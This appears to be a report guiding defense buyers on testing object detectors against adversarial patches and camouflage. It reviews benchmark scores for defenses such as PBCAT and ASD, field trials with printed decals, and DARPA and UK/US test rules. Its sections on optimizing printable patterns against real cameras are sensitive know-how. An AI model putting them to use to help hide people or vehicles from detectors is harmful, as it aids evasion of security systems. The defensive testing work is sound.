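| **Adversarially trained detector** | | | | | |
| Adaptive AdvPatch (Zhang and colleagues) | 55.46 | 63.27 | 55.46 | 72.04 | 82.13 |
| Adaptive AdvTshirt (Zhang and colleagues) | 9.59 | 35.41 | 9.01 | 30.17 | 36.84 |
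| Adaptive AdvTexture (Zhang and colleagues) | 29.08 | 44.63 | 26.05 | 28.59 | 27.57 |
| Adaptive AdvCaT (Zhang and colleagues) | 39.59 | 44.10 | 40.98 | 40.65 | 41.31 |

Li and colleagues tested ten defenses that lacked adversarial training, and the adaptive textures defeated all of them. None scored above 6.0% against either texture. FNC, which limits unusually strong features inside the detector, scored highest.

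Zheng and colleagues argue that lowering a patch's entropy also weakens it. This trade-off may hold for patches, and Jedi did keep 64.4% against AdvPatch, but its scores suggest that a texture can get around the trade-off. AdvCaT uses only four camouflage colours, so its entropy should be fairly low, but it covers the whole outfit, and Jedi scored 0.7% against it. The attacker seems to have gained more from the larger area than they lost from the simpler pattern.

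### When a defense does worse than none

AdvPatch lowered AP50 to 24.1% with LGS and 37.3% without it. LGS hardly affects scores on clean images (95.9% and 96.2%), so damage to the photographs probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Perhaps the attack on the undefended detector stopped before finding a stronger patch.

A tester could check this by applying the patch made against LGS to the undefended detector. If AP50 falls well below 37.3% there too, the undefended score was too high, and LGS may not have weakened the detector.

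Liu and colleagues also found that LGS gave almost no protection against an adaptive attacker. In their COCO tests with 100-by-100-pixel patches, a detector defended with LGS scored 35.2% under non-adaptive attack and 15.9% under adaptive attack, compared with 14.4% for the undefended detector.

UDF, another defense in the PBCAT comparison, places a trained frame around each image. It scored 19.3% against AdvPatch, again below the undefended detector, but it had already lowered the score on clean images to 69.1%.

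### Differences in how the attacks worked

Li and colleagues call SAC the best of the ten defenses against AdvPatch, at 57.1%, although Jedi scored 64.4% in the same comparison. Both figures may be too high, because they say they modified each defense's code to attack it adaptively but don't describe the individual attacks.

Zhang and colleagues attacked SAC and Jedi using straight-through estimation, but an attacker can't learn from this method how to avoid the mask. They got almost the same scores on an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

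Liu and colleagues' attack on SAC used more information about the defense. It approximated only the yes-or-no thresholds, so the attacker could use the segmenter's gradients. Zheng and colleagues repeated this attack in their benchmark, which may be why they bypassed SAC so easily. So the 57.1% is better read as SAC's score under one weak adaptive attack than as its worst case.

Zhang and colleagues attacked NAPGuard more directly, using a penalty attack. On an ordinary Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard's score fell from 85.81% in the benchmark's non-adaptive test to 47.0% in the PBCAT comparison. Adaptation may not account for the whole 39-point drop, because the two tests used different photographs and attacks. But the undefended detector's scores in the two tests differ by only 9 points, which suggests that adaptation explains most of the drop.

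### Old defenses in front of a stronger detector

Adding the same patch finders to an adversarially trained detector changes which ones are useful. The detector alone averaged 33.43% over the four attacks in the lower half of the table. LGS raised this to 46.85% and NAPGuard to 46.96%, while SAC lowered it slightly to 32.88%. ASD, Zhang and colleagues' own defense, reached 68.69%.

LGS went from harmful to useful against AdvPatch, and it was the best of the four against both textures. It forces the attacker to avoid sharp edges. An ordinary detector is apparently easy to fool with a smooth pattern, but adversarial training makes this harder. Zhang and colleagues designed the parts of ASD to complement each other in a similar way, and LGS gets some of the same benefit without having been designed for it.

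NAPGuard helped a lot against patches but not against textures. On AdvTexture, the detector scored 1.5 points lower with NAPGuard than without it. Zhang and colleagues found that patterns need more contrast to fool an adversarially trained detector, which may make patches easier for NAPGuard to find. A texture spread over a whole outfit looks less like the separate patches NAPGuard was trained to recognize.

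Adding SAC changed neither the AdvPatch score, which stayed at 55.46%, nor the clean score, probably because SAC marked almost nothing. Its segmenter does not seem to recognize patches made against the stronger detector, even though the attack was not designed to evade SAC.

Adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee protection against textures either. In the PBCAT comparison, a Faster R-CNN trained with an older method, MTD, scored 54.6% against AdvPatch but 1.4% against AdvTexture. The transformer-based DN-DETR, trained with the newer AdvOD method, scored 0.0% against AdvTexture and 0.1% against AdvCaT, even though AdvOD did much better on Faster R-CNN.

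### Doubtful results on YOLOv8

Zhang and colleagues' YOLOv8 results suggest a possible problem with the attacks. The adversarially trained detector alone scored 43.50% against AdvTshirt. Adding any of seven older defenses lowered the score, to between 20% and 26% for six of them.

SAC was one of the six, although it hardly changes images in which it finds no patch. It left the clean score almost unchanged but lowered the AdvTshirt score to 22.20%. The most likely explanation is that the attack on the undefended detector stalled at a weak patch, and that a better patch would have lowered that detector's score to close to 22% as well. If so, other YOLOv8 scores may also be too high, including ASD's 50.38% against the same attack.

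ASD's lead on YOLOv8 is also smaller than the paper's text suggests. Zhang and colleagues report a 10.15-point advantage over earlier methods, which is the gap between ASD's average of 57.81% and the 47.66% for adversarial training alone. Adversarial training with LGS averaged 53.14%, so ASD led the best earlier combination by 4.67 points. Against AdvCaT, LGS outperformed ASD, 60.42% to 53.07%.

The choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of defense. RF-DETR, a recent transformer-based detector, scored 72.74% against AdvPatch with no defense, and ASD raised this to 89.24%. The undefended DN-DETR, also transformer-based, scored 2.4% in the PBCAT paper. Either RF-DETR is much harder to fool or AdvPatch did not suit it, and a tester would need to try other attacks to find out which.

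### PBCAT and ASD side by side

PBCAT and ASD have the best published results against adaptive textures in these comparisons. Both papers use the same three attacks on Faster R-CNN and report closely matching undefended scores, so comparing their results directly is reasonable.

| System | Clean INRIA | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| ASD with AdvOD training | 96.12 | 88.00 | 70.08 | 54.64 |
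| ASD with ordinary training | 96.34 | 58.78 | 15.86 | 4.71 |

ASD with adversarial training scored about 10 points higher than PBCAT on two attacks and slightly lower on the third. However, PBCAT's scores are probably closer to its worst case than ASD's are, because the attacks on ASD may not have handled its hard threshold properly. Neither paper tests ASD in front of a detector trained with PBCAT, which is the obvious next experiment.

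PBCAT also looks stronger against old patches than against adaptive ones, though the difference is much smaller than for NAPGuard. The PBCAT detector scored 90.9% against T-SEA patches made to attack the ordinary Faster R-CNN, and 77.6% against adaptive AdvPatch.

PBCAT's scores are much lower on COCO than on INRIA. Li and colleagues attacked COCO images with a separate patch for each object, covering 1% to 5% of the object's bounding box. Under this attack, AP50 for people was 34.5% with PBCAT, 30.1% with AdvOD and 17.5% with ordinary training. COCO is harder than INRIA even without an attack, so the patches don't account for the whole difference. Still, the results show that a defense that scores near 80% on INRIA can score much lower on more varied scenes.

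PBCAT adds no step when the detector runs. ASD runs the detector four times per image, which raised the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card. A version that runs the detector only once took 23.3 milliseconds but scored 78.91% against AdvPatch, compared with 88.00% for the four-run version.

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 77.11% for ASD, but this includes two attacks that make faint changes to the whole image. The 68.69% average for the four printable attacks is more relevant to a buyer.

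### One research group behind the main results

PBCAT, ASD, AdvTexture, AdvCaT and the AdvOD training method all come from Xiaolin Hu's research group at Tsinghua University. One advantage is that the group knows how to run its own texture attacks properly. AdvCaT did far worse when Yan and colleagues ran it, and a defense tested against their version would look excellent.

But the group also had these attacks available while developing its defenses. Zhang and colleagues compared several thresholds for ASD by their scores against AdvPatch, then used AdvPatch in the main comparison. Any threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 gave similar results, so choosing the threshold this way probably inflated the score only slightly. A greater concern is that nobody outside the group has contributed a texture attack to either comparison.

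The two papers also report nearly the same results for older defenses. On an ordinary Faster R-CNN under AdvPatch, Li and colleagues report 57.1% for SAC, 64.4% for Jedi and 47.0% for NAPGuard, while Zhang and colleagues report 57.72%, 64.40% and 47.00%. This agreement is unsurprising because the papers share authors and attack procedures, and it doesn't confirm the results because a mistake in those procedures could affect both. A buyer should count these figures as one measurement.

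Developers of new defenses often compare them with older ones themselves, as *AntiStyler* (2026) does for a defense that removes a patch's visual style. They have a reason to tune their own defense carefully and less reason to tune the others. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark included no defense of their own, so it is the most neutral of the three comparisons, but most of its scores come from non-adaptive attacks.

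Another team could fill the main gaps by re-testing PBCAT and ASD against textures their developers didn't design, and by attacking NutNet and PAD through the complete defended system. The team should also publish every adaptive score, including those for the undefended detector, so that others can spot attacks whose optimization stalled.

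## Testing with printed patches in the field

Most published scores for patch defenses come from patterns that software pasted into photographs or onto rendered people. A real attacker has to print the pattern and attach it to a person or vehicle, and the camera has to capture enough of it for the attack to work. Printing usually weakens an attack, so a defended detector may do better in the field than in digital tests. But a printed test can make a poor defense look good, because a badly printed patch fails against almost any detector.

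### From the file to the sensor

Several things change a pattern between the attacker's computer and the camera's sensor, and a tester can measure or control each of them.

| Cause | What it does to the pattern | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Ink and material | The printer replaces colours it can't produce, and glossy surfaces add glare | Print a colour chart on the same material, measure it, and optimize using only those colours |
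| Panel size | A flat patch has to fit on one flat surface | Measure the roof, door or shirt front, and set the limit in centimetres |
| Lens and distance | Neighbouring details blend into one pixel | Calculate the centimetres per pixel at every range, and photograph a test chart there |
| Light | Colours and contrast shift, and shadows fall across the pattern | Repeat the test in several kinds of light, and film the patch and its control minutes apart |
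| Viewing angle | The pattern narrows, to half its width at 60 degrees from head-on | Mark out positions and report each angle separately |
| Folds in cloth | Parts of the pattern stretch or disappear | Simulate folds during optimization, then film several people walking |

Printers change colours a lot. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours. The median difference between requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. On average, the printed colours were 46% less vivid than requested.

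The printability term in many attacks uses a standard list of colours that may not match the printer in use, so it is safer to measure the printer's colours by printing and scanning a colour chart. The scan records colours under the scanner's own lamp, so for a field test it makes sense to photograph the chart outdoors as well, with the camera under test.

Some patches that can be added to a digital image are too large for the panels of a real vehicle. Software can stretch a decal across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, but nobody could stick that decal on a real truck.

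### How much detail survives

When a drone looks straight down from a height of about 40 metres, each pixel of the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated covers 0.056 metres. A square decal 2 metres wide on a truck would then be 2 / 0.056 ≈ 36 pixels wide.

The attacker may have designed it as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured squares, called texels. The number of texels across each pixel is

$$\rho=\frac{R\,g}{s}=\frac{256\times 0.056}{2}\approx 7.2$$

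where R is the number of texels across the decal, g the metres per pixel and s the decal's width in metres. Each pixel therefore averages about 51 texels, and a fine checkerboard of black and white texels would reach the detector as plain grey.

The sensor needs at least one pixel per stripe to record alternating dark and light stripes, and two are safer because the stripes rarely line up with the pixels. A stripe two pixels wide covers 11 cm, so about 18 stripes fit across the decal. Many systems also shrink the image before detection. If this system reduces a frame from 1,280 pixels wide to 416, the decal is only about 12 pixels wide.

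Shrestha and colleagues blurred the decal during optimization as much as the camera would, so that the attack couldn't depend on details the camera would lose. Without this step, a printed pattern may fail only because the camera can't resolve it.

Losing fine detail can also help the attacker. Defenses such as LGS look for sharp edges, and Shrestha and colleagues suggest that a smooth decal might be harder for such defenses to find, but they didn't test LGS or any other defense.

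### Decals on simulated vehicles

The September 2026 study is a useful example for field testers because it reports every result against a control. The researchers rendered ten vehicles from above, used seven to optimize the decals, and tested on a box truck and two pickups in 2,534 views. The control was an ordinary, unoptimized cargo marking of the same size as the decal. They counted an attack as successful if a model detected the vehicle in the clean image but not in the altered one, then subtracted the control's success rate to get the net success rate.

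One decal used evenly spaced digital colours, and the other used only colours from the printer chart. The two matched in all 17 other recorded settings. The table gives success rates in percent from one optimization run per decal.

| Detector | Digital colours | Printer colours | Control | Highest net success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
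| FCOS | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| YOLOv8n | 6.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

No detector lost more than 2.6 percentage points to the optimized pattern itself. The control accounts for about a third of the raw success rate on Faster R-CNN and more than 90% on FCOS with printer colours.

The attack on RetinaNet may have been weak, so these low figures don't prove that overhead detectors are hard to fool. The researchers optimized the decals against RetinaNet and a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The decal with printer colours had a net success of 12.7% against that segmentation model but only 1.7% against RetinaNet. An attack on another segmentation model had stalled at a net success of 0.2%, which rose to 5.6% after its objective was repaired. Shrestha and colleagues report no similar repair for the detectors.

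Restricting the decal to printable colours did not always weaken it. Over three runs per decal, the printable version clearly did better on three of the six standard segmentation models and worse on two of the four detectors. The researchers then optimized 11 more decals to find out why, but neither the number of colours nor their vividness explained the difference. Three palettes that matched the printer's in number, lightness and vividness, but had different hues, succeeded in 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of cases. Testers should therefore try more than one palette rather than assume that a poor printer will produce a weak attack.

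Camera height and angle affected the attack's success rate far more than light did. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the success rate against the segmentation model used in the optimization fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. It also fell from 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Across morning, midday and evening light, the rate varied only between 10.8% and 17.4%.

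The study also suggests that demonstrations based on a single photograph can overstate a patch's effect. An unrestricted pattern optimized separately for each image erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, while a pattern that had to work on every vehicle and view erased only 6.5% in the same images. The second figure is the relevant one for a printed patch, which has to work throughout a pass.

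### Twenty-one pairs of photographs

Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal with printer colours, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each vehicle with and without it. A scale model photographed from proportionally closer appears the same size in the image as the full-size vehicle, so it can represent a truck seen from a drone. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in all 21 of these pairs, both with and without the decal.

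Zero successes don't prove a success rate of zero. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 0.133$$

If the true rate were 13.3%, 21 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. The simulated rate for near-vertical views was 12.1%, just below that, so the test could not rule out transfer from simulation to print, though it found none. Shrestha and colleagues claim no more than this. They don't say which model the 12.1% is for, and elsewhere they report rates of 11% or less for all four detectors at every viewing angle.

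The bound may also be too low because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they come from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to seven trials, and the bound would rise to about 35%.

The decal hid a vehicle once, lowering its detection score from 0.570 to 0.356 in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. The researchers excluded this photograph because it was taken too close, not because of its result. Each pair compared a vehicle carrying a decal with a bare one. Testing a plain printed decal of the same size would have shown whether the miss was caused by the pattern or just by covering part of the vehicle.

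There were also errors in the test setup. Someone had reassembled the printed frame of reference markers incorrectly, so the researchers had to calculate distance from the model's known length instead. They also found four faults in their software and settings, each of which had produced a plausible but wrong value. In one case, the reported decal size came from a settings file instead of from the decal itself. Field teams should use a tape measure to catch that kind of mistake.

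### Overhead trials that disagree

According to Shrestha and colleagues' summary, two teams that tested printed patches from above in 2022 reached different conclusions. Hartnett and colleagues found the attack substantially harder from overhead than under the conditions of earlier work, and concluded that the real threat may be smaller than people thought. Du and colleagues put patches on and near cars, accounted for the atmosphere and viewing distance, and reported that the attack transfers to the physical world.

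Both can be right, because Du and colleagues' result shows that printed patches can work from above, while Hartnett and colleagues' conclusion is about how difficult that is to achieve. A buyer needs to know the miss rate with their own camera at their own heights, which neither conclusion provides.

Placement may explain part of the disagreement. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on the vehicle with two placements off it. One of the off-vehicle placements was the most effective in digital tests, but a different placement was the most effective in physical tests. They conclude that patches transfer and can significantly degrade detection, although Shrestha and colleagues cite the same paper for its large gap between digital and physical results. A tester who prints only the placement that did best digitally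 could miss the strongest physical attack.

### Model cars and simulators

In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared several camouflage patterns in simulation and in print. They printed each pattern on stickers, covered a 1:24 model car with them, and took about 1,200 photographs per pattern from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. The table gives AP50 in percent for an undefended YOLOv3, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

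| Pattern | Simulation | Print, average | Print, normal light | Print, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.51 | 91.31 | 91.34 | 91.69 |
| R-PGA | 2.27 | 28.40 | 18.49 | 36.37 |
| ACTIVE | 19.34 | 32.83 | 24.25 | 39.58 |
| GCAC | 12.07 | 56.17 | 23.45 | 81.51 |

The detector's AP50 was higher for all three patterns in print than in simulation, but part of the difference arose because the simulated conditions were harder for the detector. They included darkness, fog and views from directly above, and YOLOv3 scored only 52.51% in them on a car without camouflage. Relative to a car without camouflage, R-PGA reduced AP50 by 96% in simulation and 69% in print.

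The GCAC attack was stronger than the ACTIVE attack in simulation but much weaker in print. A second comparison in the paper assigns some of the simulated scores to different methods, but GCAC beats ACTIVE in both comparisons. Most of the gap in print came from low light, where GCAC had little effect. In normal light, the two were about equal. Testing only with GCAC in low light would therefore have made any detector look robust.

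Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced GCAC in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*. In their simulations, it lowered YOLOv3's AP50 to an average of 2.16% across viewing heights. Three of them also worked on R-PGA, so GCAC's poor printed result probably isn't due to unfamiliarity with the method. Liang and colleagues also printed it on a 1:24-scale car and found real conditions harder for the attack than simulated ones.

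Model cars are cheap and easy to photograph from every side, but a scaled-down test preserves only the geometry. Shrestha and colleagues note that it doesn't reproduce, among other things, how materials reflect light, a full-size vehicle's surface finish, the air between vehicle and camera, or the drone's motion. Results from model cars are therefore more useful for choosing which patterns to print at full size than for deciding whether to accept a system.

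Simulators let researchers repeat a test exactly. Liang and colleagues photographed a virtual car every two degrees around a full circle, at eight camera elevations, then repeated the tests at five distances and in five kinds of weather. Outdoors, the light would have changed before they finished. Lian and colleagues published PADetBench, a simulation benchmark, in 2025 because outdoor tests of different attacks rarely have matching conditions.

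A simulator includes only the effects its developers modelled. Lou and colleagues argue that CARLA, the driving simulator used in much of this research, oversimplifies light and materials. They built a more realistic renderer from photographs, but their pattern still lost some of its effect when printed. A simulator is useful for finding the angles and distances where a defense seems weakest, so the field team can focus on those.

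### Printed patches and a phone camera

Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from angles of up to 90 degrees on either side. They then ran patch defenses on the resulting 540 frames.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses that work well on digital images generally work with printed patches too. LGS and NAPGuard, for example, both removed a printed patch. PAD was the exception, because it tended to mistake people for patches. However, Zheng and colleagues don't describe the patches as optimized against the defenses, so these results don't show that the defenses can handle an adaptive attacker.

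The 540 frames also give little information about any particular condition. There are only 18 frames per patch, and three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations even without varying the angle.

Defended detectors scored 30% to 50% lower when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera than at other angles. At 90 degrees, a flat patch is edge-on to the camera and has no effect. If a tester spaces the angles evenly from one side to the other, only a third of the frames fall within 30 degrees, and the average will hide the worst results.

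The effect of distance differs between studies. In the phone test, AP50 rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved away, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as the attack weakening. With Liang and colleagues' printed car, AP50 fell with distance, but they think this was because the detector itself performed worse from farther away. Photographing the same person or car without a patch at each distance would separate the two explanations.

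Existing photographs can save some of this work. APRICOT, a dataset that Braunegg and colleagues published in 2020, contains 1,011 images of 60 printed patches. A vendor can run a patch finder on the dataset in an afternoon to check that the finder recognizes patches that have been printed and photographed. But the photographs can't be changed to attack a newer defense, so APRICOT provides only a non-adaptive test.

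### Whether digital tests are enough

Li and colleagues argue in the PBCAT paper that testing printable attacks digitally "is sufficient", because these attacks typically succeed more often in digital tests than in the real world. Printing errors and changes in light weaken them, so a defense that works against the digital version should work even better against the printed one. Zhang and colleagues make much the same argument for ASD.

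The premise fits the model-car results, but the physical experiments in the two papers don't test the conclusion. Both teams used videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, supplied by the creators of those attacks. Li and colleagues ran their detector on four videos and report that it found the people in most frames, but they don't give a rate. Zhang and colleagues took 192 frames per attack from videos of people indoors and outdoors, and they acknowledge that this test is non-adaptive. The clothing's designers had optimized it against an undefended Faster R-CNN.

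The table compares AP50 on these videos with AP50 under digital attacks adapted to each system.

| System | AdvTexture, video | AdvTexture, digital adaptive | AdvCaT, video | AdvCaT, digital adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.23 | 0.21 | 5.94 | 0.32 |
| LGS | 0.44 | 3.91 | 98.83 | 4.25 |
| Jedi | 80.36 | 2.30 | 92.85 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial training | 99.01 | 29.08 | 100.00 | 39.59 |
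| ASD with adversarial training | 100.00 | 70.08 | 100.00 | 54.64 |

In the videos, Jedi looks like a good defense against both kinds of clothing, but adaptive textures defeat it almost completely. ASD's perfect score on the same videos is therefore weak evidence that ASD would stop clothing designed to defeat it.

The top row also suggests that printing doesn't have to weaken an attack much. Both the real and the rendered clothing were designed to fool the undefended detector, so these scores don't reflect any difference in adaptation. The detector scored almost the same against real and rendered AdvTexture clothing, and AdvCaT was only slightly less effective when printed. The people and scenes differ, however, and the creators may have supplied their best footage. Most of the gap between video and digital scores for the defended systems probably comes from adaptation.

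Li and colleagues' argument also covers only what printing does to the attack, but the camera can affect the defense too. PAD got worse in the phone test because it masked people, which was unrelated to the strength of the patches. Blur could remove the fine detail that a patch finder needs while leaving the broad shapes that fool the detector. Fog can make an object harder to detect even without a patch. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, AP50 for a car without camouflage was 79.01% in fog and at least 90% in the other weather conditions.

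If a system does well against adaptive attacks in digital tests, it is worth testing in the field. If it fails, it doesn't need a field test unless the buyer has evidence that the digital attack couldn't work once printed.

### Designing a physical adaptive test

A physical adaptive test uses printed patterns that the tester optimized with the defense switched on. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, for example, an adversarially trained detector looked very robust until the researchers tested it with printed clothes designed to defeat it.

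That detector is a single network, but a defense that edits the image before detection needs the same kind of test on the complete system. The following design combines the controls from the decal study with the adaptive attacks a tester would already have built for the digital tests.

1. **Fix the system and the conditions.** Use the delivered camera, software and confidence threshold. Write down the distances, heights, angles, light and weather that the test has to cover. Leave automatic exposure and video compression as they will be in service.
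2. **Measure what the camera can record.** Photograph a colour chart, printed on the intended material, with that camera in that light. Photograph a striped chart at the shortest and longest ranges to find the finest detail that survives. Measure the surfaces that could carry a patch.
3. **Optimize with the defense switched on.** Build the measured colours, blur, sizes and angles into the attack, along with folds if the pattern goes on cloth. Make several patterns with different kinds of attack and try more than one placement. Record how often each pattern should succeed according to the simulation.
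4. **Print the controls too.** For each adaptive pattern, print an unoptimized pattern of the same size in the same colours. Also print a pattern optimized against the undefended detector. Check the size and colours of every print before filming.
5. **Film matched passes.** Have the same person or vehicle follow the same route with each print and with none, in random order and within a short time. Repeat with other people or vehicles and on other days. The number of passes depends on the miss rate that the buyer is willing to accept.
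6. **Run every system on the same footage.** Save the video before the defense alters it, then process it with and without the defense. If the defense makes random choices, process each pass many times with new random numbers.
7. **Count misses by pass.** Use only the conditions in which the system detects the object without a print. Report how often the object escapes for a whole pass as well as the share of frames in which it is hidden, and give separate results for each distance, angle and light level. Subtract the control's rate to find the pattern's own effect, but keep the raw miss rate, because an intruder who escapes behind a plain square has still escaped.
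8. **Improve the patterns and print again.** If a pattern does much worse than the simulation predicted, compare the footage with the simulated images to find out why. Correct the simulation, optimize again and repeat the field test. A serious attacker could do the same, so a single round of printing is a weak test.

The prints made for the undefended detector serve as a positive control. The tester should check whether they work on that detector before interpreting the defended system's results.

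| Undefended detector, prints made for it | Defended system, adaptive prints | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Many more misses than with the control | Many more misses than with the control | The defense fails under these conditions |
| Many more misses than with the control | About as many misses as with the control | Evidence for the defense, provided the adaptive patterns also went through several rounds |
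| About as many misses as with the control | About as many misses as with the control | No evidence either way, because the printing or the attack was too weak |
| About as many misses as with the control | Many more misses than with the control | The defense may be causing the misses itself, for example by masking the person along with the pattern |

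## Writing the acceptance requirement

If a contract asks only for a detector that is "robust to adversarial attack", the vendor can try to satisfy it by replaying old patches. The main US manual and the UK directive on military AI both call for some attention to deliberate deception, but neither requires the buyer to run an adaptive attack or print a patch, so buyers who want those tests have to write them into the requirement.

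### What the US and UK rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which shows whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire testing, which examines, among other things, how well it survives attack. Live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems must include "evasion", which the manual defines broadly enough to cover any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, including an adversarial patch. But the manual sets no standard for how hard the test team must try, so a team could arguably comply by reusing a patch that someone else made for another detector.

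Two other provisions are useful to a buyer. Test organizations are supposed to help shape contracts so that they get access to the developer's models, including the trained parameters needed for a full-access adaptive attack. They also have to keep an independent test dataset that the developer never sees. A buyer can likewise withhold some patches from the vendor until the tests are over.

The department also publishes guidebooks for tests during development. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives models' sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Guidebooks only give advice, so a buyer who wants a particular test still has to put it in the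 contract.

In the UK, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, has several binding requirements that bear on patches:

- Security analyses must consider adversaries who use a misleading input to make the AI give a wrong output.
- Where a system may end up outside the conditions it was designed for, assurance must cover how it behaves there. The directive notes that adversarial action may be one cause.
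- After an update, testers must check existing behaviour as well as new behaviour.
- If a test took place in an environment other than the final system, someone must analyse the differences and deal with them. This applies directly to patches pasted into photographs.

The directive's sections on verification, security and assurance do not mention adaptive attacks or printed patches. Its cover note says the directive is in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The ministry plans to review the directive at least every two years, so buyers should check for a newer edition.

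In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It gives buyers and vendors a common vocabulary, but it does not set a pass mark for detectors.

### What DARPA's programs tested

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has dealt with patches in two programs. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (described on DARPA's *GARD* page), developed defenses, a software testbed called Armory, and the APRICOT photographs of printed patches.

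GARD planned to test defenses against adaptive attacks in at least one scenario, which used a classifier of overhead images. According to Armory's documentation, that scenario would also include black-box and white-box attacks, and all the attacks would be digital. GARD's seventh evaluation included object detectors, but it too scored only digitally composed patches, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024).

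Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, part of GARD's published results, gives scores for two patch attacks on simulated street scenes. It has no defended score for the camera-only detector under the stronger attack, because the defense, JPEG compression, was "not fully differentiable" in the software. Testers can usually get around that problem by substituting a smooth function on the backward pass. A contract should therefore treat a missing result as an unfinished test rather than a pass.

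A test team doesn't have to write everything from scratch, because Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*, a successor to Armory, is public. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) lists Armory among its test tools in its slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA's GARD program was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the CDAO.

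The second program comes much closer to an acceptance test. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) sets out two nine-month field exercises, the first against self-driving ground vehicles and the second against drones. Each includes four week-long experiments, and the red team, which plays the attacker, can improve its tools between them. The red team can use printed patches, which have to work in the field despite differences in viewing angle, changing light, weather and glare.

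The solicitation rules out handing over model weights before an attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), issued later the same month, adds that the exercises will use several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". Improving the defenses is outside the program's scope, although the red team will share feedback with the developers.

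SABER scores its red team with

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the attack's time and cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for P and 0.25 each for T and C. An attack that cuts performance to 20% at the maximum time and cost scores 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7. One that only halves performance, at half the time and cost, scores 1/0.5 = 2. This ranking makes sense for a red team that has to choose between attacks. A buyer should record time and cost separately, because an enemy may well have the time and resources for the slower attack that does more damage.

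DARPA doesn't appear to have published any exercise results. Kitware (2026), one of the contractors, announced its two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026. If the program's 24-month schedule began then, the drone exercise won't start until about June 2027. The Pentagon's operational test office is a partner in the program, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. SABER may therefore eventually influence the official rules, but for now buyers have no official patch test to copy.

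### A requirement in six stages

The following requirement is a judgment based on how published defenses have failed, and no official body has adopted it. Cheap tests come first, so that a weak system fails before anyone pays for a field trial.

| Stage | What a pass shows | Main cost | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean performance | The defended system finds ordinary objects on the buyer's own footage | Collecting and labelling the footage | Anything about attacks |
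| 2. Library of known patches | The system copes with patches that anyone can download | Mostly computing time | How it copes with a patch made to beat it |
| 3. Digital adaptive attacks with full access | A team with the weights and the defense's code failed to hide objects in software | Weeks of skilled work, computing time, and legal terms for access | What the camera does to the defense, or what a better team would find |
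| 4. Printed adaptive patches with size-matched controls | The strongest patterns found so far fail in front of the real camera | Printing, a test site and days of filming for each round | Results with other patterns or in conditions nobody filmed |
| 5. Second team's attempt | The earlier passes didn't depend on one team's blind spots | About as much as stage 3, plus any new prints | That no successful patch exists |
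| 6. Re-testing after each update | The evidence still applies to the version in use | Mostly computing time, if the buyer kept the attack code | Resistance to attacks invented since, unless the team adds them |

**Clean performance.** This stage also identifies the conditions in which later results will be meaningful. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors in 100 simulated combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even without an attack. The contract should list such conditions as limits of the system.

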